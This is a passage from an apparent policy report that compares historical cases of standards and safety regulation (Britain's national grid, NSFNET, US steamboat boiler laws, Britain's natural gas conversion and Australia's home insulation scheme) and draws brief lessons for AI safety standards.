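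Generation costs fell by 24% over the same period, according to the Electricity Council. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because power stations were already becoming more efficient. In 1921, North Tees burned less than half as much coal per unit as a leading station of 1903. *Variable Costs and the Visible Hand* (Foreman-Peck and Hammond, 1997) uses a statistical model of costs between 1932 and 1937 to isolate the effect of the new system, and estimates that it cut generating costs by a third. The paper also suggests that relying on persuasion may have given up further savings about half that size. If so, the protections that got the Act through Parliament kept generating costs higher than they could have been.

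These are the costs of making electricity, and households also paid for local delivery. The Act tried to pass the savings on by tying companies' price limits to their dividends and letting councils use surpluses to cut prices. Household consumption grew about eightfold between 1926 and 1939. But the Act did not reorganise the hundreds of local distributors. Only 4% of rural households had electricity in 1929, and 30% of all households did in 1933. In 1936 an official committee recommended compulsory mergers among distributors. The government accepted the idea in principle but did not act on it before the war.

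Linking the stations also meant that a generator failure in London could cut off power in Kent, which couldn't have happened when the towns had separate systems. On Sunday 29 July 1934, with some lines out of service for maintenance, three generators at two London stations stopped. Thirteen other stations took up the load for a quarter of an hour. Then another generator cut out, the remaining lines overloaded, and much of South-East England lost power for up to two hours. The Board had not planned its Sunday operations for losing two big stations at once.

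### Nationalisation and sale

Parliament nationalised the industry in 1947, and the state then owned the power stations and local wires as well as the grid. From 1958 the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) ran generation and transmission in England and Wales. The government broke up the CEGB and began selling the industry in 1990.

The merit order survived the sale, but the owners' bids now determined the ranking, instead of a planner ranking the stations by cost. According to the economist Kay, the government's advisers designed an electricity pool in which generators bid a price and a quantity, and the grid's controllers picked the best bids. Every generator then received the highest price that the pool had accepted.

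Evidence on the sale is mixed. *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB* found gains from more efficient generators, a move away from nuclear power and lower emissions. It also found costs from more expensive French imports, the reorganisation itself and gas-fired stations that companies built too early. Early price controls were generous to the regional distribution companies, and by 1994 most households had seen no benefit in their bills. The regulator then announced price cuts averaging 14% from April 1995. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the British Market Model* (Newbery, 2019) lists controlling market power among the things Britain has had to learn about since the sale.

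### A free backbone for researchers

In 1986 the National Science Foundation opened a network, NSFNET, to give American researchers access to five supercomputers. It was a backbone, a long-distance network that carried messages between smaller campus networks across the country. It began with six sites and ran at 56 kilobits a second, about as fast as a late dial-up modem. By 1991 it had sixteen hubs and ran at 45 megabits a second, roughly 800 times faster, according to Analysys Mason's *This year marks the 30th anniversary of the fully commercial internet*. Research networks used it for free.

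The NSF required TCP/IP on its network, so a university that wanted the free link and the supercomputers had to adopt it. This cost less than converting to 50 hertz. TCP/IP can join unlike networks, so a campus could leave its internal wiring and machines largely unchanged and adapt at the point of connection. British engineers could not do this, because alternating current keeps the same frequency from the generator to the motor in a customer's workshop. That difference helps explain why Britain needed a national levy to pay for its standard, while the NSF needed only to offer free data transport.

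TCP/IP also benefited from open rules. Engineers proposed and revised them in public documents called Requests for Comment. Vermeer contrasts this with the closed, formal procedures of older standards bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. Any manufacturer could study the standard, which made it easier to adopt regardless of who paid for the backbone.

### The rule against commercial traffic

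The NSF attached a second condition, the acceptable-use policy. From 1988, traffic on the backbone had to support "scientific research and other scholarly activities". A company could not use the backbone for ordinary business, even if it was connected to one of the regional networks.

The NSF left most enforcement of its acceptable use policy to others. It kept the power to interpret the policy, while the regional networks wrote its terms into their arrangements with customers, according to BTW Media's *The acceptable use policy as an invisible allocation rule*. The NSF did not control what regional networks carried on their own lines. A regional network could serve a bank, for example, but had to send the bank's cross-country traffic by a route other than the NSF's backbone.

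Private companies built those other routes. Three of them, CERFnet, PSINet and AlterNet, formed the Commercial Internet Exchange to promote business use of the internet and to exchange traffic without using the public backbone. Vermeer says the NSF meant its decisions to encourage private long-distance networks. The ban on commercial traffic helped because it left businesses with a need that the free network didn't meet. The ban also split the internet into research and commercial sides, with awkward connections between them.

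The NSF loosened the policy in stages, and people interested in the history still disagreed about the dates decades later. A new version in June 1990 described the purpose as support for research and education in academic institutions. In *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, a discussion on an internet-history mailing list, John thought the change in wording was small but important, because service providers could now sign up customers without asking about their scholarly purpose. The NSF's website dated the admission of commercial traffic to March 1991. Press (2015), in the same discussion, pointed out that the June 1992 policy text doesn't fit that claim, and Curran (2015) replied that the policy had changed significantly in both 1991 and 1992.

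The 1991 change was modest. It admitted the research arms of profit-making firms "when engaged in open scholarly communication and research", according to the history website Living Internet. Even so, traffic grew very fast, and by January 1992 the backbone carried a trillion bytes a month, about as much as one laptop can store today.

### The handover

Stephen Wolff, who directed the NSF's networking division, distinguished two steps that people often confused. Commercialisation meant letting businesses use the internet and sell services on it. Privatisation meant ending the federal government's role in providing or subsidising the network. In principle, the government could privatise the network by giving the subsidy to universities instead of the network operator. Universities could then buy service from private companies, and nobody would need to argue about acceptable use.

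In 1993 the NSF set out a new design in which private companies would run the long-distance networks. The NSF would pay for three access points where those networks could exchange traffic, and for a routing arbiter to keep the exchange orderly. It would also support a new high-speed network for research. In April 1995 it shut down the old backbone, and the universities and regional networks moved to private carriers.

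Vermeer thinks the early internet may be a best case for a technology that the private sector leads with public help. The government bought the first systems, when they were still a risky purchase, and then stood back. Critics of what followed have two main complaints:

- Internet service providers have since merged, and some people argue that the internet has lost the competitive character that it began with.
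- The handover left the networks free to decide whether and how to connect to one another. According to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, the NSF laid the foundation for having no regulation of these connections, and its approach fed into the decision of the Federal Communications Commission, the American communications regulator, not to regulate internet services.

Governments also lost influence over the design of the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the engineering body that now maintains the internet's technical standards, once refused an American government request to change them so that authorities could more easily get lawful access to communications.

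The NSF did not make security a condition of access. Its rules covered the purpose of traffic, through the acceptable-use policy, and how to send it, through TCP/IP. A university could follow both rules without checking who was using its machines or keeping intruders out. The NSF could have required more in the late 1980s, when nobody else was offering a free link across the country. By the early 1990s this would have been harder, because a network that disliked the terms could buy service from a private company.

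It's hard to know whether a security condition would have done much good. In the 1980s the users were mostly researchers, and few people could have foreseen which dangers a commercial internet would bring. A government with more control might also have used it badly. American export rules had already weakened encryption, and engineers refused the request for easier access partly because they thought such access would harm network security. Vermeer declines to say whether stronger government control would have been better or worse.

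### What access could enforce, and for how long

The two builders controlled similar parts of their networks and let other people own the rest.

| | British grid | NSFNET |
|---|---|---|
| What the state controlled | Main transmission lines | Long-distance backbone |
| What others ran | Power stations and local supply | Campus and regional networks |
| Standard for joining | 50 hertz | TCP/IP |
| Who paid | All electricity suppliers, by levy and tariff | The NSF |
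| Other terms | The Board decided when selected stations ran | No ordinary commercial traffic |
| After the state left | A regulator controlled prices | No regulation of connections between networks |

In both cases the standard held because people needed the network and couldn't join it without adopting the standard. The best evidence is Britain before 1926. The Commissioners already had an official frequency and the legal power to order suppliers to adopt it, but most of the conversion happened only after there was a grid to join and someone else to pay for the work. The American evidence is a little weaker because TCP/IP was open and already in use on other public networks, so it might have become the standard without the NSF.

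Control over access worked well for enforcing rules that the network itself needed, like a common frequency, because a supplier that ignored them couldn't connect. The acceptable-use policy was harder to enforce. A message about a sale looks much like a message about an experiment when it crosses a backbone, so the NSF had to depend on regional networks and their customers to follow it. Most safety rules, including those that governments might write into AI procurement standards, are also hard to enforce through access, so they need someone to check compliance.

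The standards outlasted public ownership. Britain still runs at 50 hertz and the internet still uses TCP/IP, because changing either would now mean changing everyone's equipment. But when the NSF withdrew in 1995, it lost the chance to add new conditions. Britain set up a regulator when it gave up ownership of its network, which made it possible to correct the government's early mistake over distribution prices four years later. The NSF left no equivalent regulator, so anyone who later wanted security rules for the internet had to find some other leverage over the companies that ran it.

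## Steam boilers: from explosions to an enforced safety code

Private owners spread steam power across the United States with little direction from government, building the steamboats, picking the routes and hiring the crews themselves. Steam power is therefore a test of safety codes rather than of public construction. On the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, passenger traffic grew from 31 million miles in 1825 to 1.4 billion in 1852. The federal government passed its first boiler safety law in 1838, 22 years after the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat, and its first effective one in 1852.

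### How a boiler fails

The usual western steamboat boiler was a closed iron cylinder, mostly full of water, with a fire at one end. Two wide tubes, called flues, carried the hot gases through the water. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) gives its typical size as 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. A boat might carry seven boilers.

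Steam pushes outward on the boiler wall and can split the cylinder along its length. The pull on each square inch of iron is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. At a pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, a boiler with a 21-inch radius and a quarter-inch wall has a pull of 9,240 pounds on each square inch of iron. Sound wrought iron can bear several times as much when it is cold, but the pull doubles if rust eats away half the wall's thickness. Design World, an engineering magazine, lists rust as the most common cause of boiler explosions.

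Overheating is the other danger. Water keeps the flues cool, and if its level drops, the fire heats the exposed metal and weakens it. On early steamboats the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires going at landings to save time, and most explosions happened at or near the dock.

Water under 110 pounds of pressure doesn't boil until about 173°C. When a boiler's wall splits, the pressure drops suddenly and much of the water turns to steam at once. The steamboat Knoxville blew up at New Orleans in December 1850, and the blast threw its iron safe over two other boats and into a third, according to a captain's account in Bernhardt (2008), *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*.

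Few of the people running these boilers knew any of this theory. Some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. Many believed that water inside a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded, or that a boiler could burst only if the pressure rose suddenly.

### Federal money for experiments

The first deadly explosion came in June 1816, on the trial run of the Washington in Ohio. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and several states followed, but a state could not regulate boats that crossed its borders. A federal court refused to apply Louisiana's law to a boat that passed through the waters of ten states between New Orleans and Pittsburgh.

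In 1830 the Helen McGregor exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, for a report. Steamboat owners refused to help his investigators. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, was studying the same problem, and he offered to pay for experiments. The Institute asked for about $1,500. Historians usually call the funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

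The Institute built a large iron boiler and a small glass one that let its committee watch the water. To test the belief that cold water flashed into explosive steam, the committee injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam. The pressure fell, and it fell further when they added more water. In an abandoned quarry, they also raised the pressure slowly in boilers until the boilers burst, which disproved the idea that only a sudden rise was dangerous. A separate group heated samples of iron and copper and measured how much strength they lost.

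The committee also tested fusible alloys, which were designed to melt at a set temperature and let steam escape before the boiler got too hot. France already required them. The Institute found that steam pressure could squeeze some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which changed its melting point. Alexander Dallas Bache, who led the work, suggested sealing the alloy inside a metal tube.

By 1837 the Institute had published its findings with a draft law. It recommended minimum thicknesses for boiler plate, a list of permitted metals, and a test of every boiler at three times its working pressure. Few people on the rivers saw the report, because the Institute printed only 500 separate copies.

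### Why the Act of 1838 failed

In April 1838 the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati with about 300 people aboard, and estimates of the death toll range from 150 to more than 180. Congress passed a law within three months but left out nearly all the Institute's technical advice.

Under the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, an owner who needed an inspection applied to a federal judge, who appointed someone "skilled and competent" to do it. The owner paid the inspector five dollars. The inspector had only to state an opinion on whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use", because Congress set no pressure limit and prescribed no test. Congress barred anyone with a stake in making engines from serving as an inspector, but an inspector's income still depended on owners coming back.

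Ten years later the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, collected complaints about the law from customs officers. Mashaw (2008), in a history of early American administration, sets out what he learned:

- Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who wanted to be inspectors.
- One person could inspect both the hull and the boiler, though hardly anyone understood both.
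- A boat that travelled long distances could choose the most lenient inspector on its route, and inspectors competed for the fees.

Under the law, captains and engineers also faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter if their negligence killed someone. But juries would not convict for simple carelessness. Federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first decade and won nine. In six of those nine, the defendant later had some or all of the penalty lifted. Passengers rarely sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

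One of the law's few specific rules required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, and this may have caused accidents. Burke heard that under some conditions opening the valve by hand could set off an explosion.

Steamboat owners argued that they needed no safety law because the risk of losing a boat already made them careful. A committee of the U.S. Congress replied in 1840 that most owners were groups of investors who ran their boats through agents. The person who decided how hard to fire the boiler was often not the one who would lose money in an explosion. Insurers could have corrected this by charging more for dangerous boats, but by 1842 they had stopped covering steamboats for losses from boiler explosions.

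### The Act of 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced a three-page law with a fourteen-page one. The new Act applied to steamers that carried passengers, and it changed who inspected them and what the inspectors checked.

| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the inspectors | A judge, when an owner applied | The judge, the customs collector and a supervising inspector |
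| Who paid them | The owner, per inspection | The Treasury, by salary |
| Test for a boiler | The inspector's opinion | Water pressure at 1.5 times the working limit |
| Engineers | The owner judged their skill | Inspectors licensed them each year |
| Main sanction | Fines and trials | Loss of a certificate or licence |

Inspectors set each boiler's pressure limit by comparing its strength with that of a standard boiler. The standard was a new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron plate, which could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch. A boiler 48 inches across made of the same plate could work at about 96 pounds. The U.S. Congress later capped all boilers at 150 pounds.

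The inspector tested a boiler by filling it with cold water and pumping up the pressure, to 165 pounds for a boiler rated at 110. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaked or split instead of exploding, and the owner couldn't easily dispute the result.

Owners could no longer shop for a lenient inspector either, because once one board had refused a boat a certificate, no other board could inspect it until the owner had fixed the faults. Inspectors had to give their reasons for a refusal in writing, and the owner could appeal to the supervising inspector. The president appointed the nine supervising inspectors with the Senate's approval. They met every year as a board to write rules, and had many in place before the Act took effect on 1 January 1853.

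The Act kept some criminal penalties, including a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison for tying down a safety valve. But the Board complained that federal prosecutors were slow to act, so inspectors relied mainly on licensing. A boat without a certificate couldn't legally carry passengers, and an engineer who lost his licence couldn't work. Governments later based nuclear regulation on the same power to refuse permission in advance.

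Enforcement had gaps. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported in 1853 that ferries, tugs and all steamers under 150 tons were exempt. The magazine also thought that inspectors in its district were too easy on owners, and it blamed their readiness to accept excuses for the fact that most steamboats there were still not ready months after the law should have been in force. In a letter in the magazine's *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer complained that the new president's administration had removed good supervising inspectors for political reasons. He said that in two districts, neither of the supervising inspectors could stop a steamboat's engines to save his life.

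The people best qualified to be inspectors came from the industry. The supervising inspector for Boston had apparently once stood trial for manslaughter after a steamboat sank while racing and fifteen passengers drowned. The jury acquitted him. Engineering was barely a profession yet, so Congress accepted that it had to recruit such people, but it barred inspectors from any case in which they had an interest.

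### The safety guard

The 1852 Act also required fusible alloys, which had given the Franklin Institute trouble. A Pittsburgh inventor, Cadwallader Evans, had built them into a "safety guard" that warned the engineer of dangerous heat. Bernhardt describes how the Treasury promoted the guard and had it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. The guard seems not to have worked well. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and resented losing control of their machinery, while officials wanted the guards because they didn't trust the engineers. The engineers had won this dispute by the early 1860s.

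Mashaw, by contrast, concludes that the inspectors ran their own affairs, because the Board's published proceedings show almost no contact with the Treasury after 1855. Bernhardt worked from letters in the National Archives, which record pressure that might not appear in official minutes. Both could be right if the inspectors controlled most of the Board's work and the safety guard was an exception.

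The Board's own approach to new inventions was more cautious. It tested dozens of them, and when it approved one, it told local inspectors not to rule out others that worked as well. This was closer to a performance standard, which sets the result a device must achieve, than to a design standard, which specifies the device. The pressure test was also a performance standard, and it outlasted the fusible alloy guard.

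### How much safer did steamboats get?

Deaths fell after the Act, but probably by less than the official figures show. The inspectors reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after, a fall of 80%. But the earlier count came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier count is also about double the truth, the real fall was nearer 60%. The Waterways Journal, a trade paper, puts the fall at only 35% over the first eight years.

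None of these counts allows for the growth in traffic. Langlois and colleagues compiled a new list of explosions on the western rivers and divided it by the miles that passengers and crew travelled. The table shows averages of their yearly rates.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1838–42 | 12.7 | 163 |
| 1843–47 | 9.8 | 73 |
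| 1848–52 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 2.2 | 42 |

The rate of explosions had already fallen by almost two-thirds before the 1852 Act. This weakens the best-known history of the steamboat laws, John Burke's 1966 article, in which an unregulated system was failing until Congress stepped in. Steamboat travel was dangerous, but by the late 1840s the death rate from boiler explosions per mile traveled was about the same as that of American cars in the mid-1940s. Builders were making better boilers, and ownership was shifting to smaller groups, who had more reason to supervise their crews.

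Langlois and colleagues projected that if the earlier trend had continued, explosions per mile in 1853–60 would have averaged more than two and a half times the actual rate. The Act of 1838 made no measurable difference.

The drop in explosions after 1852 was probably too sudden to be only a trend, but the Act was not the only change. Around 1850, steamboats began using glass water gauges and separate pumps that fed the boilers even at the dock. In 1849 the government had printed 10,000 copies of Commissioner Burke's report, with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that spreading this knowledge may have done more for safety than the regulations did. Their paper is a first draft and covers only eight years after the Act. By 1860 the gap between the projected and actual rates had shrunk a good deal, so the Act may mostly have brought forward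 improvements that were coming anyway, though several years of fewer explosions still saved many lives.

Mashaw puts more weight on the inspectors. Good technical knowledge had been in print since 1836, and France had used stricter rules since 1823, but neither helped American passengers while the law was weak. The Act of 1852 even cut the Institute's recommended test from three times the working pressure to one and a half, with no evidence for the change, and explosions still fell. A moderate test that someone carried out seems to have been better than a strict one on paper. But the test could work only because a boiler's main weakness shows up under pressure, and AI safety standards have nothing so simple to measure.

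The Act also influenced people it didn't regulate. Owners of exempt boats asked for inspections, some of them refused to hire engineers without a licence, and insurers used the inspection certificate to decide which boats to cover.

### The Sultana and the insurers

In April 1865, the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis with 2,300 people aboard, many of them Union soldiers just freed from Confederate prisons. More than 1,500 died. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, the inspection service escaped blame because inspectors had certified the boat for only 376 passengers. The Act enforced that limit only afterwards, by letting anyone sue for the fare plus ten dollars for each extra passenger, which did nothing to keep people off the boat.

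The Sultana disaster added to public demand for safer boilers and helped start a new kind of insurance. *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes the first companies to offer inspections together with financial incentives to take part. The best known, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, opened a year after the explosion.

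The insurer's inspector had a different incentive from the five-dollar inspector of 1838, because his employer paid for the damage if he passed a bad boiler. Some inspections covered the inside of the boiler. On other visits, the inspector looked only at the outside and checked that the gauges and safety valves worked, so he could miss a great deal. In 1897, an inspector named Shields had been in a boiler room in Rochester, New York, for less than five minutes when the boiler exploded and killed him, according to a reprint in Farm Collector. His company had examined the inside some time earlier.

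Insurers inspected boilers only for owners who bought coverage. Federal inspection covered boats, because Congress had clear authority over navigation, but Congress left factories to the states. The Hartford company recorded 170 boiler explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking shops had the most, with 47. By 1897 the company was counting 365 explosions a year. Some of the increase must reflect the growing number of boilers and better records, but private inspection had clearly not solved the problem.

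In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz contrasts nineteenth-century France, where the state set technical standards for boilers, with Britain, where the government left safety to the industrialists.

### A model code and its slow adoption

In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and dozens of workers died. In 1907 the state passed a law that set up a board to write detailed rules for building and inspecting boilers. Massachusetts factory owners now faced the same kind of regulation that steamboat owners had faced since 1853.

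Other states began to write rules too, so a sound boiler that a manufacturer built for one state might be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers responded with a model code, completed in 1914, that any state could adopt in place of its own rules.

The Society had no power to make anyone follow the code or to appoint a national inspector to enforce it. Its rules became binding only where a state or city wrote them into law, and that took decades. Boiler makers had good reason to support adoption, because a single set of rules let them sell one design across the country. In a state without a boiler law, an owner could still buy a cheap boiler that failed the code, unless an insurer objected.

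### Wiring rules and tested appliances

Similar institutions developed sooner for electricity, largely because bad wiring burned down insured buildings. Fire insurers wrote their own wiring rules in the 1880s, and competing versions soon appeared. In the 1890s, insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on a single National Electrical Code, which cities could adopt as law. Electricians in cities that did so needed an inspector's approval, while elsewhere the code mattered mainly because insurers could refuse cover or charge more.

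Inspectors could test every boiler on a boat, but the country had too many appliances, such as lamps and switches, to inspect each one. In the same decade, insurers in Chicago backed a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested samples, listed the products that passed, and checked at the factory that later units matched the sample. The maker could then put the laboratory's label on those units.

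The label was voluntary, so the pressure to obtain it came from buyers, insurers and lenders. The Electric Home and Farm Authority, for example, insisted on labelled appliances, which gave manufacturers a reason to submit their products even where no law required it.

Relying on insurers also shaped which dangers got attention. A fire insurer paid for a burned house but not for a farmer killed by an electric shock, so it had much less reason to write rules about shocks.

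## British gas conversion and Australian home insulation: how fast the work went

A safety code is harder to enforce when thousands of installers are working in private homes at once and the government wants them to hurry. Britain faced this problem between 1967 and 1977, when its state-owned gas industry converted the cookers, fires and boilers of 13 million households to burn natural gas. Australia faced it in 2009, when the government paid firms to insulate more than a million ceilings. The British programme finished slightly early, after ten years. The Australian government shut its programme down after one year, by which time four young installers had died.

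### Why the appliances had to change

In the early 1960s British gas customers burned town gas, which gasworks made mainly from coal. The coal gas in it was about half hydrogen and contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Natural gas, which drillers found under the North Sea in 1965, is about 91% methane. It holds roughly twice as much heat per cubic foot and has to mix with air before it burns. A natural gas flame can lift off a burner built for town gas, so fitters had to change the burner and often the pilot light and pressure too.

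The industry could instead have turned natural gas into town gas at central plants, without changing anything in people's kitchens. Thomas's *Lessons Learnt*, a history that gas network companies sponsored with a future change of fuel in mind, gives the planners' 1966 estimates. Conversion would cost £400 million, plus £110 million for a national pipeline, while making town gas would cost more than £2 billion because the old pipes couldn't carry enough of it to meet rising demand.

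Twelve regional gas boards ran the programme, and a national Gas Council coordinated them. They consulted the public very little. A household could accept natural gas or switch to another fuel at its own expense. In return, the law required the boards to pay for converting domestic appliances.

### The trial on Canvey Island

The North Thames Gas Board first tried conversion on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. The island was next to a terminal for imported natural gas, and engineers could easily isolate the island's pipes from the rest of the network. In spring 1966, surveyors counted 22,500 appliances belonging to 7,885 customers. The board divided the island into 24 sectors and brought in 250 fitters, who got only a two-day course because they were already experienced.

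The work took from May to August and went less smoothly than the board expected. The board had planned to take 1,500 appliances away to a workshop but took about four times as many, because wash boilers and gas fires were hard to alter in people's homes. Conversion cost £32 to £40 per customer instead of £25. The Consumers' Association said the trial would count as a success only if the boards eliminated its many problems in later conversions.

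Burton on Trent followed in 1967, with 25,000 customers. Its first districts included wealthy suburbs where many homes had central heating, and planners learned to size a district by its number of appliances instead of its number of customers. Some of the manufacturers' conversion kits had missing parts or the wrong size of gas jet, so the industry added checks at the factories. About a fifth of conversions needed a second visit, known as a call-back.

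By the end of March 1968, nearly two years after the first conversion, the gas boards had converted about 50,000 of their more than 13 million customers.

### How fitters converted a district

Long before fitters arrived in a district, surveyors visited every home and looked up each appliance in a manual from Watson House, the industry's laboratory. By late 1967 the manual listed about 8,000 models, each with a seven-digit number that the stores used to choose which kit to send. Surveyors photographed any appliance they couldn't identify.

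Engineers then installed valves to cut the district off from its neighbours. They tested the valves several weeks before the conversion, usually after midnight, when gas use was low. They closed all but one and watched the flow and pressure. If they couldn't hold the pressure slightly below normal, gas was probably coming in through an unmapped pipe.

On conversion day, fitters started at about 7.30 or 8 in the morning by turning off the gas at every house. If nobody was home, engineers cut off the supply outside. They let natural gas into the district only after confirming that every house was off. They burned the old gas at flare points in the street until the flame turned neat and blue. Fitters then went back to each home, tested the pipes for leaks and usually converted the cooker first, so people could cook that evening. The remaining work took up to five days. A call-back team stayed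 in the district for about three more weeks.

This order meant that a missed house held up everyone else, which was annoying but safe. But in one North Thames district somebody left a valve open, and natural gas flowed into an area still on town gas. The board had to shut off the supply, and afterwards it put one person in charge wherever two areas met.

The industry had fewer than 14,000 skilled manual workers it could train, and it needed most of them for their normal jobs, so contractors supplied most of the 10,000 or so people in the field. Thirteen training centres taught recruits for four to six weeks, and the industry soon added a period of supervised work. Anyone who failed the final test didn't get a job. Fitters earned bonuses for working faster than the standard time, but the pay schemes penalised call-backs.

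### North Thames stops work

In January 1969 the North Thames board stopped converting premises because it had too many call-backs. During the stoppage it retrained fitters, lengthened their training course and built up its stock of kits, some of which had run short. It also set up mobile offices where customers could report faults in person, and gave each area its own repair team. When it started again it converted 800 premises a week instead of 4,000, and planned to speed up after the winter.

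The national programme continued during the stoppage because the other boards kept working. Between the summer of 1969 and the following winter, engineers studied about 70,000 faults across the country. Many were in basic cookers and water heaters that they had assumed would be easy to convert. Manufacturers redesigned their kits as a result, and the new versions replaced about 60% of the originals.

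### Public alarm and the Morton inquiry

By 1970 newspapers were running headlines like "Killers in the Kitchen". The boards had reported 71 accidents, 24 of them causing injury, among their first half a million converted customers, according to Hansard's *North Sea Gas Accidents*. In February 1970 the MP Joel Barnett asked for an independent inquiry and for a halt to conversions until it had finished. He quoted a vicar who kept meeting people "in a state of real fear" (Hansard, 1970). He had also heard that some fitters had only two or three weeks' training.

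Harold Lever, the minister responsible, agreed to the inquiry but refused the halt, which he said would be enormously expensive. He argued that the work was improving:

- Call-backs had fallen from one in four conversions to one in five, and even ordinary installations of new town gas appliances had needed them one time in ten.
- Gas of all kinds had killed 755 people in 1966 and 272 in 1969.
- Natural gas explosions had killed one person in 1968 and nobody in 1969.

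Deaths did fall, but this was poor evidence about the fitters' work. The total included suicides, and it fell mainly because gasworks were switching from coal to methods that left less carbon monoxide in town gas. Deaths from the fumes of burning gas are a better test, since a badly converted or badly vented appliance can cause them. In 1969 natural gas made up just over 10% of the supply and accounted for three of the 50 such deaths. If it had been as dangerous as town gas, we would expect about five. The difference could easily be chance, so Lever's figures ruled out a disaster but not a modest rise in risk.

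Lever chose Frank Morton, a professor of chemical engineering at Manchester, to lead the inquiry into the safety of natural gas as a fuel. Another MP wanted it to cover the running of the conversion programme as well, but Lever said he didn't think that was necessary (Hansard, 1970).

Morton reported in July 1970 that natural gas carried no greater risk of fire or explosion than town gas, and that homes and pipes should be safer after conversion. He also upheld one common complaint, that pilot lights and electric igniters were often less reliable afterwards. Thomas relies partly on the Gas Council chairman's account of the report, and the chairman stressed the reassuring parts.

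The report made 14 recommendations, including a register of gas installers and a joint committee on safety in the home. By November the government had carried out five of them, according to Hansard (1970). Others had been in a Gas Bill that lapsed at the 1970 election. The register also stemmed from an earlier gas explosion, which killed five people at Ronan Point, a London tower block, in 1968. Thomas describes how it led to a drive for better standards of gas fitting.

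The Gas Safety Regulations came into force in 1972 and gave the industry's standards more legal weight. In Scotland, for instance, local councils had to repair the unsafe flues that fitters were finding in homes. Nobody had ever inspected every gas appliance in the country, and the surveys turned up blocked pipes, illegal installations and appliances from the nineteenth century. This caused a good deal of resentment, because the boards had advertised conversion as free but usually charged customers for fixing old defects.

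Some dangers appeared only later. The mains had about 24 million joints with jute seals, which damp town gas had kept swollen. Natural gas was dry, so the seals shrank and the mains leaked. Engineers eventually fixed the joints by spraying a chemical fog into the pipes. A second inquiry, in 1977, found that serious explosions had become less common but that the public had not had enough warning about the hazards of gas.

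### What ten years of conversion cost

The boards converted their last customers in September 1977, having altered about 35 million appliances. The work cost £577 million, against the 1966 estimate of £400 million, according to Hansard (1977). Because inflation was high over that decade, the cost was well below the estimate in real terms. It averaged about £43 a customer, and the industry paid it from its revenues, without a subsidy.

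A minister said afterwards that only one customer in 1,000 had complained. That figure seems to understate how unhappy people were, since about one in five conversions needed a second visit in 1970 and a fifth of the customers polled in Burton were unhappy with some part of the work. Thomas asked 37 people who had worked in the industry at the time about the minister's praise. Most agreed with it, but some thought complaints were more common than the official figures.

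Britain's conversion took ten years, but Philadelphia converted 685,000 customers in about six months in the 1960s. It used an intermediate gas during the change, which let engineers work in districts of 50,000 customers. A technique like this can make a fast rollout safe, but it requires engineers who know the equipment very well.

### A stimulus programme designed in a weekend

On a Friday afternoon in late January 2009, the prime minister's department called an official in Australia's environment department. She and a colleague had two days over a holiday weekend to devise and cost a scheme to insulate ceilings across the country, according to *The Best Laid Plans* (2017), a teaching case from ANZSOG, a school of government. Prime Minister Kevin Rudd announced the scheme on 3 February as part of a A$42 billion package to protect jobs during the global financial crisis.

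Insulation looked like a good choice because about 40% of Australian homes had none and builders who had lost work could learn the job quickly. The government planned to insulate 2.7 million homes in two and a half years for about A$2.8 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Home Insulation Program* (2010). The department wanted five years because its computer systems and staff were already overloaded with other programmes. The government refused because a slower scheme would have done little for the economy.

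### How the rebates reached installers

For the first five months of the Australian program, a householder paid the installer and then claimed back up to A$1,600. Officials checked each claim, which could take eight weeks. This arrangement slowed the work, but paying first also gave householders some reason to look at a quote before spending their own money.

From 1 July 2009 the government paid installers directly, and most householders paid nothing. This raised the number of rebates from about 3,500 a week to about 35,000. The number of firms in the business grew from about 200 to 10,834 registered over the life of the scheme. Peak demand was about two and a half times what the department had expected.

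The department assumed that householders would check the quality of the work. ANAO thought this unrealistic, because householders had usually paid nothing and would have had to climb into the roof to check. By March 2010 inspections had found 150 cases where someone had claimed a rebate without installing anything, and after the scheme closed officials identified about 4,000 possible fraud cases.

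### Training and warnings

Registered firms had to agree to follow building codes, carry insurance and ensure that employees held a general construction safety card. At first, installers didn't need relevant experience, a trade qualification or an insulation course, as long as their supervisor had one of the three. The department had paid for a national training course but didn't make it compulsory. Requiring it would have slowed hiring, which was the scheme's main purpose.

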